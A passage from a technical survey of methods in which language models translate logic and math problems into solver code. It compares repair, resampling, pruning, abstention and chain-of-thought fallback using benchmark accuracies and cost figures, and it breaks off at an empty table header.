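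A model that misread a sentence when translating it may misread it again when making the comparison. Repair also depends on how close the first translation is to the correct one. Kirtania and colleagues found that their method still did badly when the two were completely different. In such cases, a new translation is more likely to work than another edit.

### Several translations instead of one

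LINC samples ten translations at a temperature of 0.8 so that they vary. It discards those that Prover9 cannot parse, without trying to repair them, and takes a vote over the results of the rest. A tie goes to the answer that came first.

Discarding unparseable attempts is most useful with weaker models, which make more syntax errors (38% for StarCoder+, a small open model, and 24% for GPT-3.5). Accuracy on FOLIO rose with the number of samples for LINC but not for chain-of-thought, which has no unparseable attempts to discard.

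Voting cannot help when most of the translations contain the same mistake. Ni and colleagues built a LINC-style system for AR-LSAT with GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose from 38.2% with one translation to 44.7% with ten, but was no higher with twenty.

In *Divide and Translate*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced CLOVER, a method that works on single sentences. It responds to their finding that when Logic-LM translated AR-LSAT with GPT-4o, accuracy was good for simple sentences but fell sharply for logically complex ones. For example, given "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days, and on no other days," the model translated the first half correctly but wrote a formula for the second half that is true of every possible schedule, so it ruled nothing out.

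CLOVER has the model split a sentence into its simplest statement and the parts that depend on it. The model then adds the parts back one at a time and translates each longer version, so the last formula covers the whole sentence. The model can split and translate a sentence in several ways, which produces a pool of candidate translations.

A solver removes candidates that have syntax errors or cannot be satisfied, then groups the rest by logical equivalence. One way to choose is to take the largest group. This vote is finer than LINC's because it can separate formulas that happen to give the same final answer, while still counting equivalent formulas that look different as the same translation.

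The other way handles mistakes the model makes consistently. Suppose one candidate formula requires only that Sales be toured on two consecutive days, and another also rules out any other days. The solver looks for a schedule that satisfies one formula but not the other, such as touring Sales on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. The language model then checks whether that schedule fits the original sentence. It does not, so CLOVER drops the first candidate. Checking a concrete schedule is much easier than writing the formula.

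According to figures Ni and colleagues collected, CLOVER with GPT-4o had an execution rate of 59.7% and an execution accuracy of 78.3% on AR-LSAT. Each sentence passes its own check, but CLOVER doesn't test whether the sentences together make a sensible problem.

### Draft-and-Prune

Draft-and-Prune, the 2026 system from Ni and colleagues, adds such a test. For each problem it makes up to 20 independent attempts, each in these steps:

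1. **Draft a plan.** The language model writes in ordinary language which people or things the problem involves, what values they can take, and how each sentence becomes a constraint. A temperature of 1.0 makes the plans differ.
2. **Write the program.** The model turns the plan into code for the solver, at temperature 0. The variety comes from the plans, and the code stays conservative, which avoids the extra syntax errors of sampling programs directly.
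3. **Repair.** If the program fails, the model sees the code and the error message and corrects it, at most twice.
4. **Test every option.** The solver checks each answer option against the constraints. For a "must be true" question an option passes if the constraints entail it, and for a "could be true" question if it is consistent with them.
5. **Prune.** The system keeps the attempt only if exactly one option passes.

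The surviving attempts then vote, and if none survive the system abstains.

Pruning works because a mistranslated multiple-choice exam question seldom has exactly one valid option. As a rough illustration, suppose a wrong program accepts each of five options independently with probability one half. It accepts exactly one option with probability 5/32, or about 16%, so requiring exactly one valid option eliminates about 84% of wrong programs.

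With GPT-4 and 20 attempts on AR-LSAT, pruning raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. Nearly all of the system's advantage over a plain vote comes from pruning. It made no real difference on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction because accuracy there was already above 98%.

Pruning lowers accuracy when there is only one attempt. GPT-4 scored 41.8% on AR-LSAT with a single unpruned attempt and 36.4% with a single pruned one. A program that accepts several answer options sometimes yields the right answer by luck. Pruning discards these programs, so it helps only when other attempts can replace them.

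Writing a plan first raised the accuracy of a single unpruned attempt with GPT-4 from 36.4% to 41.8% on AR-LSAT and from 94.9% to 99.6% on PrOntoQA. Varying the plans helped more. When Ni and colleagues raised the plan temperature from 0 to 1.0 with GPT-4o, about 39% of attempts were correct at either setting, but the share of problems with at least one correct attempt in 20 rose from 61.3% to 83.9%, and final accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.0%. At 1.3, the attempts themselves got worse and final accuracy fell to 70.9%.

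Even at the best setting, the failed attempts are concentrated on certain problems. For 37 of the 230 questions, none of GPT-4o's 20 attempts was correct. If every question had the same 39% chance per attempt, almost all of them would have had at least one correct attempt. Those 37 questions account for most of GPT-4o's 50 errors. In 24 of them no program survived pruning, so the system could detect the failure, and in the other 13 only wrong programs survived. In the remaining 13 errors, a correct program survived but lost the vote.

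When a program accepts several answer options, the system can split half a vote among them instead of discarding the program. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.7%.

Newer models need less help. With 20 attempts GPT-5.2 reached 93.9% on AR-LSAT and Gemini 3 Flash 95.7%, and both did better with pruning than without. Both also did better than a vote over the same number of chain-of-thought answers. Ni and colleagues ran three other models with ten attempts each, and compared them with a single chain-of-thought answer:

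| Model | Chain-of-thought accuracy (%) | Draft-and-Prune accuracy (%) | Share of problems with a surviving program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0 | 93.8 | 99.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 99.1 |

Ni and colleagues found that one of the benchmark's test questions did not match its text and eight had wrong labels, so a perfect reasoner would score about 96%. Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5 already score about that high. The solver does not improve Kimi's accuracy, but it still provides a program that someone can inspect for nearly every answer.

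### A formal language that the model can write

Some failures come from the target language, and more attempts in the same language will repeat them. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024) reran SatLM on ProofWriter in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, and its execution rate dropped from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 kept leaving out one bracket in the code for "for all". A line of ordinary code can correct that error, so sampling ten more translations would have been a poor fix.

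They then compared three solvers, using one worked example per prompt and no repair. GPT-4o's translations of FOLIO ran 84% of the time in Prover9's language and 40% of the time in Z3's. No solver suited every model. On the version of ProofWriter that allows "unknown" as an answer, Gemini 1.0 Pro did best with Z3 (93%, compared with 87% for Prover9 and 49% for Pyke), while almost all of GPT-4o's Pyke translations ran. But only 79% of GPT-4o's answers with Pyke were right, compared with 96% with Prover9.

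Beiser and Penz (2025) show in *Making LLMs Reason?* that a home-made format can be fragile. With GPT-4o-mini and repair turned off, translations into the format that Logic-LM uses for Pyke ran on every PrOntoQA problem but on no ProofWriter problems. Translations into Answer Set Programming, an established language of logical rules, ran on 79% to 95% of ProofWriter problems, depending on the prompt.

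The highest execution rate in that range came with the worst accuracy. When Beiser and Penz replaced meaningful predicate names with p1, p2 and so on, 95% of the programs ran, but only 52% of those gave the right answer. When they kept the names and added comments from the problem text, 90% ran and 77% of those gave the right answer. Tuning the prompt for execution rate alone would therefore favor the less accurate version.

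How often a translation runs also depends on how the symbolic language suits the kind of problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, had GPT-4 translate each benchmark into three languages. On the ordering puzzles of LogicalDeduction, 32% of translations ran in first-order logic, 74% in logic programming and 94% as constraints for Z3. On ProofWriter, 98% ran in first-order logic, 98% in logic programming and 68% as constraints.

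Their system therefore asks the model to choose a language before it translates, using a prompt that describes what each is good for. On a mixture of three benchmarks, the execution rate was 96%, against 83% for the best single language. The solver gave the right answer on about 95% of the problems, against about 71% for first-order logic. The published overall scores are somewhat higher because they appear to include random guesses for translations that failed. On any one benchmark, letting the model choose beat the best fixed language by less than two points. Someone who knows what type of problem to expect can pick the language in advance, as Logic-LM does.

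In these experiments, the language is chosen before the first attempt. They also suggest switching to a different language for the retry, since a model that always omits a bracket in Z3 code need not make the same mistake in Prover9's notation.

### When to stop retrying

Most of the benefit of error messages comes from the early retries. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* reports accuracy with at most one, two and ten attempts. After each syntax error, the model tries again with the error message included. The figures below are accuracy percentages on GSM-Hard. Prolog is a logic programming language.

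| Model and language | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Prolog, no worked example | 49 | 63 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, Prolog, one worked example | 73 | 77 | 78 |
| GPT-4o, Python, no worked example | 75 | 76 | 76 |
| GPT-4o, Python, one worked example | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| CodeLlama-13B, Python, one worked example | 29 | 33 | 35 |

In the first row, the second attempt adds 14 points and the next eight add 8 in total. After ten attempts, 80 of the 1,319 problems still had no program that ran. GPT-4o scored higher on its first attempt with one worked example in the prompt (73%) than on its tenth without one. On logic-grid puzzles, in which each house has a different owner, pet and so on, retries made no difference to GPT-4o's Prolog programs, but a worked example raised accuracy from 43% to 83%.

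Ni and colleagues tested different limits on repair rounds, using GPT-4o with a single attempt per AR-LSAT problem. Accuracy was 36.1% with no repair, 40.0% with one round, 45.7% with two and 36.5% with three. They conclude that extra rounds can make programs run without making them correct, and they set the limit at two.

The counts behind these percentages do not support a limit that precise. Of 230 programs, 202 ran without repair, 222 after one round, 224 after two and 225 after three. The third round could affect only the six programs that still failed after two, yet the number of right answers fell by 21. The second round made only two more programs run, yet right answers rose by 13. Changes that large must come from differences between runs, probably in the sampled plans. The first round did fix 20 of the 28 broken programs, which left only eight for later rounds to fix.

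Fresh samples keep paying for longer than repairs do, but they cost more. Ni and colleagues counted the tokens, the word fragments that language models process and providers charge for, on AR-LSAT with GPT-4o:

| Attempts | Draft-and-Prune accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem | Chain-of-thought vote accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 6,257 | 34.1 | 2,008 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 31,283 | 36.8 | 10,040 |
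| 10 | 72.2 | 62,567 | 37.7 | 20,081 |
| 20 | 78.0 | 125,134 | 38.4 | 40,162 |

Five attempts at Draft-and-Prune used fewer tokens than 20 chain-of-thought answers and scored 26 points higher, so a larger token budget does not explain the gain. But the returns diminish quickly. Going from one attempt to five takes about 1,000 tokens per point of accuracy gained, and going from 10 to 20 takes about 11,000. About five-sixths of the tokens in each attempt are input, mostly the worked examples in the prompts. Removing the examples halves token use but lowers accuracy at 20 attempts to 55.3%.

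Ni and colleagues give every problem the same number of attempts, which wastes computation when the first few agree. A system could stop as soon as several surviving programs give the same answer, and keep sampling only when programs fail or disagree. Even then, more samples would eventually be unlikely to help, because each failure makes it more probable that the model always gets that problem wrong. With GPT-4o, chain-of-thought was right barely a third of the time, so it was worth retrying up to that point before falling back on it. With Kimi-K2.5, a single chain-of-thought answer is already as accurate as ten attempts with the solver, so only a user who needs the program has a reason to make those attempts.

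## The case for giving no answer

When repair and resampling have failed, a system can also return no answer. A failed translation can be a sign that the model misunderstood the problem, in which case a prose answer could repeat the misunderstanding. A system that abstains answers fewer problems, but it should be right more often when it does answer. Researchers call this selective prediction and judge it by coverage, the share of problems the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct.

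### What SatLM's silence achieves

SatLM runs once and abstains if Z3 returns an error, a contradiction or more than one answer. It has no fallback, and Ye and colleagues leave re-prompting to future work.

The SatLM paper compares SatLM with program-aided prompting, in which the same model writes a Python program and the interpreter runs it. The table gives the paper's 2023 results with code-davinci-002. The figures are percentages of all problems, except in the last row. GSM-SYS is a set of 547 harder GSM8K problems, most of which need a system of equations.

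| | GSM8K, Python | GSM8K, SatLM | GSM-SYS, Python | GSM-SYS, SatLM | CLUTRR, Python | CLUTRR, SatLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.7 | 71.8 | 43.3 | 69.4 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| Incorrect | 25.7 | 21.2 | 52.5 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 7.7 |
| Error or timeout | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 20.1 | 3.5 |
| Contradiction (UNSAT) | – | 1.5 | – | 2.4 | – | 15.5 |
| Several answers (AMBIG) | – | 3.4 | – | 5.0 | – | 5.0 |
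| Coverage | 98.4 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 79.9 | 76.0 |
| Selective accuracy | 73.8 | 77.2 | 45.2 | 77.1 | 73.7 | 89.9 |

The largest gap in selective accuracy is on GSM-SYS, where SatLM scores 77.1% and Python 45.2%. Abstention explains little of this gap, since SatLM still scores 69.4% and Python 43.3% when every abstention counts as a wrong answer. SatLM does better because Z3 can solve equations that the model would otherwise have to rearrange itself.

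GSM8K is a better test of abstention because SatLM and Python solve almost the same number of problems. SatLM's rate of right answers was 0.9 percentage points lower than Python's, and its rate of wrong answers was 4.5 points lower. SatLM therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a fifth of the credit for a right one.

The solver's checks still miss most mistakes on arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, SatLM failed to give the right answer on 28.2% of problems and abstained on only a quarter of those. It abstained on a third of its failures on GSM-SYS and three quarters on CLUTRR. The Python programs stopped with an error on 6%, 7% and 49% of their failures on the same benchmarks, respectively, so the solver's extra checks help on all three.

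Abstaining does less harm when the system samples several translations, because the vote excludes failed ones. With 40 samples per problem, SatLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.8% to 84.8%, and accuracy with Python rose from 72.7% to 82.4%. Draft-and-Prune's uniqueness test relies on the same effect.

### When a fallback answer is worse than none

Let *L* be the penalty for a wrong answer, relative to the reward for a right one, and let *q* be the fallback accuracy. Under the scoring rule used earlier, fallback beats abstention only when *q* > *L* / (1 + *L*). Rearranging this gives the largest penalty at which fallback still pays:

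*L* < *q* / (1 − *q*).

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the idea of such a threshold to work by Chow in 1970, long before language models.

Ye and colleagues did not run chain-of-thought on the problems that SatLM left unanswered, but they did report its accuracy on each whole benchmark. Assuming that it does equally well on the unanswered problems gives these estimates:

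| | Unanswered (%) | Chain-of-thought accuracy (%) | Right answers added (points) | Wrong answers added (points) | Fallback pays while *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.0 | 62.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| GSM-SYS | 10.0 | 46.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| CLUTRR | 24.0 | 40.8 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 0.7 |

On CLUTRR, fallback would raise SatLM's accuracy from 68.3% to 78.1%, but it would also raise the share of wrong answers from 7.7% to 21.9%. Anyone who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one should prefer no answer to fallback.

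The assumption behind these estimates may not hold, because problems that are hard to translate may be hard in general. In the LINC study, GPT-4's chain-of-thought was right on 58% of the problems that the solver route got wrong, compared with 75% overall. The same proportional drop here would lower the limits on *L* to about 0.9 for GSM8K and 0.5 for CLUTRR. But a missing bracket or a forgotten total is little evidence that a problem is hard to reason through, so chain-of-thought may do as well on problems with those errors as on any others.

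The estimates are also for a model from 2023. Kimi-K2.5 answers 95.7% of AR-LSAT questions correctly with chain-of-thought. If it did as well on the questions where translation fails, fallback would be better than giving no answer until the penalty for a wrong answer reached about 22 times the reward for a right one. For exam-style problems, accuracy alone is now a much weaker argument for giving no answer.

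### Errors priced in dollars

Benchmarks rarely specify *L*, but it can be estimated for income tax. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested models on 100 invented cases that ask how much US tax someone owes. In the solver route, the model turns the tax rules and the case into a Prolog program. If the program doesn't return a usable result within 10 seconds, the system gives no answer.

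A refusal costs $270, the average cost of filing a return according to the US tax authority. An answer that is too high costs the excess tax. An answer that is too low costs 20% of the shortfall if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax owed, and nothing otherwise.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
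| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, solver | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, two direct answers that agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 |
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, solver | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answer | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 |
| DeepSeek-R1, solver | 38 | 10 | 52 | $250 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two direct answers that agree | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 |

GPT-5's direct answers were right 76% of the time and still cost more than refusing every case. A right answer saves the $270 cost of refusing, while a wrong answer costs about $1,250, or $980 more than refusing. That makes *L* about 3.6, so a direct answer needs to be right 78% of the time to be worth giving. Direct answers cost more on average than refusing for all nine models that Jurayj and colleagues tested.

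With the solver, GPT-5 got 23 fewer cases right than when it answered directly, but it cost less than half as much. Its wrong answers also cost less, at about $240 each. If the system had answered the 34 refused cases directly, at the usual $299 each, the total would have been slightly higher than with refusals. That difference is small, and a few very large errors dominate the averages. The 90% margin of error is ±$288 for GPT-5's direct answers and ±$29 with the solver.

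The DeepSeek-R1 results show that abstaining well does not require a solver. Sampling two direct answers and refusing unless they matched cost $94 per case, compared with $250 for the solver route. For GPT-5, this method also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the solver. It cost more only because its nine wrong answers were expensive, and the margin of error is again very wide ($270).

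More caution can also raise costs. When Jurayj and colleagues supplied hand-written Prolog versions of the tax rules and five similar worked cases, GPT-5 got 86 cases right and 9 wrong, refused 5, and cost $15.78 per case. Requiring two translations to agree cut the wrong answers to 6 but raised the refusals to 10 and the cost to $29.28 per case. The five extra refusals account for the entire $13.50 increase, so avoiding three errors saved no money.

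### Better warnings than a crash

Whether a program runs is a crude test of whether to trust it. The result is also the same however serious an error would be, so a system that abstains only when the solver fails can't abstain more often when errors are more serious.

One way to be stricter is to test each formula against examples. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) has the model write one situation that fits each constraint and one that breaks it. The solver then checks that the formula allows the first and rules out the second. In one puzzle, Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty formula requires only that there is some type they don't both repair. In the model's example of a violation, both repair televisions. The faulty formula allows this, so the check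 fails.

With GPT-4, answers that passed every check were right 94% to 100% of the time on five benchmarks, and all were right once Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected faulty labels. Coverage was much lower, ranging from 21.7% on AR-LSAT to 75.2% on ProofWriter.

Withholding every unverified answer would discard many correct ones. The system's overall accuracy on AR-LSAT was 71.3%, so its unverified answers must have been right about 65% of the time. Withholding them is better only if *L* is above 1.9. On PrOntoQA every unverified answer was correct, so withholding them would have gained nothing. Raza and Milic-Frayling's system returns these answers, marked as unverified, and uses chain-of-thought when no program runs.

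A graded uncertainty score would let the designer choose how often the system abstains based on the stakes. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled several programs for the same problem and measured how much their grammatical structure varied. They found that abstaining on the most uncertain programs cut error rates by 14% to 100%, depending on the model and task.

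That range is wide because the score works much better in some settings than in others. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, a wrong program had a 93% chance of looking more uncertain than a right one, but o3-mini made so few errors there that this figure is based on only a handful of cases. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the same benchmark, the chance was 54%, barely better than a coin toss. Combining many such scores in a trained predictor raised it to 76%. A designer would have to test the score on each new model and task before relying on it.

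### Leaving the choice to the model

A simpler system would tell the language model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide when to abstain. Benchmarks usually reward guessing, so models have had little incentive to learn this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in each question.

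They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored lower than a system that never answers.

Small open models respond even less to the stakes, but the wording of the prompt can greatly change how often they abstain. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence required for an answer from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

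These questions tested factual recall, so the results may not carry over to logic puzzles, but they suggest that even a crude check outside the model is worth having. Training could reduce the need for one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a single model that learned to answer or abstain according to a target in the prompt. A model's confidence is also somewhat informative already. In a study of medical questions, *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had lower confidence on the items they marked "unknown".

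### When the text does not settle the question

A solver can also return "neutral" instead of yes or no when the translation runs perfectly, because the formulas entail neither the statement nor its negation. This is the correct answer when the text leaves the question open, but it is little more useful than no answer to a user who needs a yes or no.

*Know Your Limits* examines this with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the statement follows from the clause, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers relabelled 400 examples from the ContractNLI benchmark so that a statement counts as following only if the clause guarantees it without added assumptions. This moved 89 examples to "neutral". Adding edited variants brought the total to 610 examples.

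The table shows accuracy in percent for three methods. In the second, the model reads the formulas and judges for itself what follows.

| Model | Model reads the clause | Model reads the formulas | Z3 runs the formulas | Translations that never ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
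| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Every model did better by judging the formulas itself than by running Z3 on them. *Know Your Limits* attributes this to the models supplying assumptions that are missing from the formulas. Without those assumptions, Z3 can only return "neutral". Failed translations count as wrong, which also explains part of the gap. Excluding them raises Z3's accuracy with DeepSeek from 45% to about 59%. But all of Claude's translations ran, and Z3 still scored 8.5 points lower than Claude.

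The strict labels complicate this explanation because they penalize unsupported assumptions. An assumption can improve the score only when the clause supports the statement but the translation left something out, and it does harm in other cases. Models that read the clause directly accepted a statement that the clause did not guarantee in 12% to 30% of all examples, compared with 1% to 13% for Z3. Z3 made the opposite mistake more often, returning "neutral" for statements that did follow in 5% to 27% of examples, compared with 1% to 10% for the models.

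Defenders of the models usually reply that any competent reader would make some of these assumptions. For example, one clause covers all information, in whatever way or form it is disclosed, but the strict label for "Confidential Information may include verbally conveyed information" is "neutral" because the clause doesn't say that speaking is a way of disclosing information. A lawyer who couldn't make that inference would be little help to a client. Readers also assume that a contract doesn't require anyone to break the law, although few contracts say so.

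Other assumptions are less safe. A clause may restrict the use of information to the purpose of its disclosure, while the statement refers to purposes "stated in the Agreement". These are the same only if the agreement defines the purpose, which it may not. People also find it hard to judge whether a statement follows. The study's two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether a statement followed or was neutral.

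*Know Your Limits* proposes, but does not test, an alternative to guessing or giving no answer in such cases. The solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change "neutral" to a definite verdict, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. In the disclosure example, the lawyer would only have to confirm that speaking counts as disclosing. This requires a translation that runs and is accurate, so it would not help with the failures that make SatLM abstain.

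## How often fallback fires and how much accuracy it recovers

Fallback is better than giving no answer only if its answers are right often enough. Pan and colleagues do not report fallback accuracy for Logic-LM, and Ni and colleagues do not report it for the systems they compare, but both give enough other figures to calculate it.

### Fallback accuracy in Logic-LM

If every failed translation goes to fallback, the fallback rate is 1 minus the execution rate, and rearranging the formula for overall accuracy given earlier yields:

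fallback accuracy = (overall accuracy − execution rate × execution accuracy) / (1 − execution rate).

In 2023, Logic-LM with GPT-4 answered 43.0% of AR-LSAT problems correctly, and more than half of those correct answers came from its chain-of-thought fallback. The fallback handled 67.4% of the problems and got about 35% of them right, which contributed 23.5 points to the overall accuracy. The solver contributed the other 19.6 points.

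On FOLIO, fallback supplied 14.7 of GPT-4's 78.9 percentage points of accuracy and gave the correct answer about 73% of the time. The table shows the same calculation as numbers of problems, using the 2023 results without self-refinement. It omits PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction, where almost every translation ran.

| Model and benchmark | Problems sent to fallback | Right | Right if guessing | Fallback accuracy (%) | Chain-of-thought accuracy on the whole benchmark (%) |
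|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 155 of 230 | 54 | 31 | 35 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 41 of 204 | 30 | 14 | 73 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | 6 of 600 | 5 | 2 | 83 | 68.1 |
| GPT-3.5, AR-LSAT | 205 of 231 | 44 | 41 | 21 | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | 68 of 204 | 41 | 23 | 60 | 57.8 |
| GPT-3.5, ProofWriter | 76 of 599 | 43 | 25 | 57 | 48.3 |

Pan and colleagues round their percentages, but only one set of whole numbers fits each row, so rounding adds almost no error to these counts. The totals differ slightly because they also have to fit the percentages. The AR-LSAT test set has 231 questions according to the paper, but GPT-4's score with Logic-LM corresponds to a whole number of correct answers only if the total is 230.

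Small samples are a bigger problem. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's fallback accuracy runs from 28% to 43% on AR-LSAT and from 58% to 84% on FOLIO. The six ProofWriter problems are too few to support any conclusion.

For GPT-3.5 on AR-LSAT, the interval runs from 16% to 28%, which includes the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Fallback raised the score from 6.5% to 25.5%, but guessing would have raised it by almost as much, so gains from fallback should be compared with gains from guessing. GPT-4 did much better on the same test, with 54 right answers where guessing would give 31.

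In the last two columns, fallback accuracy is never well below the model's chain-of-thought accuracy on the whole benchmark. It would be if problems that are hard to translate were also hard in general. The AR-LSAT rows are weak evidence, because fallback handled so many of the problems that its accuracy could hardly differ from the overall figure. The FOLIO and ProofWriter rows are more informative, and fallback did slightly better than the overall figure in both.

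In the LINC study, by contrast, GPT-4's chain-of-thought was clearly less accurate than usual on the problems that the solver route got wrong, but the solver had been able to run most of the translations for those problems. The Logic-LM figures support the previous section's suggestion that a syntax error is little evidence that a problem is hard to reason through. They do not cover contradictions or multiple solutions, because Logic-LM never sent those cases to fallback.

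### Compared with chain-of-thought alone

The 23.5-point difference on AR-LSAT is between using fallback and giving no answer. Choosing between Logic-LM and plain chain-of-thought requires a different comparison, because the two do the same thing on problems that go to fallback.

Suppose the fallback answers match those from the chain-of-thought baseline, as they almost always should at temperature 0. The two systems then tie on every fallback problem, and the whole difference between them comes from problems where the solver ran:

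Logic-LM accuracy − chain-of-thought accuracy = execution rate × (execution accuracy − chain-of-thought accuracy on the same problems).

For GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, the left side is 43.0 − 35.1, or about 8 points. Dividing by the execution rate of 32.6% gives a lead of about 24 points for the solver on the problems it could run. The same method gives the chain-of-thought figures for the other benchmarks:

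| Benchmark (GPT-4, 2023) | Execution rate (%) | Solver accuracy where the translation ran (%) | Chain-of-thought accuracy on the same problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 32.6 | 60.0 | about 36 |
| FOLIO | 79.9 | 80.4 | about 70 |
| ProofWriter | 99.0 | 79.6 | about 68 |
| LogicalDeduction | 100 | 87.6 | 75.3 |
| PrOntoQA | 100 | 83.2 | 98.8 |

The AR-LSAT row covers 75 problems. The solver got 45 right and chain-of-thought about 27, a gap of 18 that is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap on FOLIO is 17 problems out of 163, which could more easily be due to chance.

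In the first four rows, the solver was the better choice whenever it could run, and fallback kept Logic-LM from losing accuracy when it could not. On PrOntoQA, the one benchmark where GPT-4 would have done better without the solver, Logic-LM scored more than 15 points below plain chain-of-thought. Fallback never fired there because only a grammar error triggers it, and every translation ran.

### The same systems with and without fallback

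Ni and colleagues collected AR-LSAT scores for four systems under both policies. The last two columns below follow from each system's reported execution rates. A Draft-and-Prune program counts as usable only if it survives pruning.

| System and model | Accuracy without fallback (%) | Accuracy with fallback (%) | Gain (points) | Fallback rate (%) | Fallback accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
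| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | 19.56 | 43.04 | 23.5 | 67 | 35 |
| Logic-LM++, GPT-4 | 21.18 | 46.32 | 25.1 | 68 | 37 |
| CLOVER, GPT-4o | 46.80 | 62.80 | 16.0 | 40 | 40 |
| Draft-and-Prune, GPT-4 | 78.43 | 80.65 | 2.2 | 8 | 27 |
| Draft-and-Prune, GPT-4o | 78.00 | 82.83 | 4.8 | 10 | 46 |

Fallback adds less as translation improves because it fires less often. Its accuracy varies much less than how often it fires. The first three systems send 40% to 68% of problems to chain-of-thought and answer 35% to 40% of those correctly, close to the 35% and 36% that GPT-4 and GPT-4o score on the whole benchmark with chain-of-thought.

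Draft-and-Prune's fallback accuracies are rough because they come from few questions. GPT-4 answered about 5 of roughly 19 correctly, and GPT-4o about 11 of roughly 24. The confidence intervals (12% to 49% for GPT-4 and 28% to 65% for GPT-4o) overlap widely. GPT-4o's chain-of-thought did at least as well on these questions as it does on AR-LSAT generally, even though 20 separate attempts had produced no usable program for any of them.

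Scores that include fallback can mislead anyone comparing translation methods. Draft-and-Prune with GPT-4 leads Logic-LM by 59 points without fallback but by 38 with it, because chain-of-thought adds the most accuracy to the system whose translations fail most. Fallback can also reverse a ranking. Draft-and-Prune scores marginally higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-4o when it abstains, but about two points lower when it falls back.

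Fallback also distorts the comparison between Logic-LM and Logic-LM++, though by less. Logic-LM++ leads by 1.6 points without fallback and by 3.3 points with it. Both systems use GPT-4 and send about the same share of problems to chain-of-thought, so the extra 1.7 points don't come from better formulas. They amount to about four more questions that chain-of-thought happened to get right.

Fallback raised no system's score by as much as one point on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA or LogicalDeduction. Ni and colleagues list Logic-LM at 88.00% on LogicalDeduction without fallback and 87.63% with it. Replacing missing answers cannot lower accuracy, and every translation ran on LogicalDeduction, so fallback had nothing to replace. The drop must therefore come from rounding, and differences of a few tenths of a point in these tables are not meaningful.

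### Execution rates of newer models

For newer models, the fallback rate limits how much accuracy fallback could add. Ni and colleagues ran three models on AR-LSAT with ten attempts per question. They do not report fallback scores for these models, but few questions were left without a surviving program. Answering all of those questions correctly would gain about one question out of 230 with DeepSeek-R1, two with Kimi-K2.5 and 16 with GLM-4-plus. If GLM-4-plus were as accurate on those 16 as it is overall with chain-of-thought, it would get about half of them right.

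Results that allow ten attempts don't show how often a single translation fails. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) gives each model one attempt, with no repair or voting. If the translation does not run, the answer is a random guess among the options. The four main models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's reasoning model and GPT-5, and the figures below are averages over three runs.

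| Model | ProofWriter, chain-of-thought (%) | ProofWriter, solver (%) | LogicalDeduction, chain-of-thought (%) | LogicalDeduction, solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
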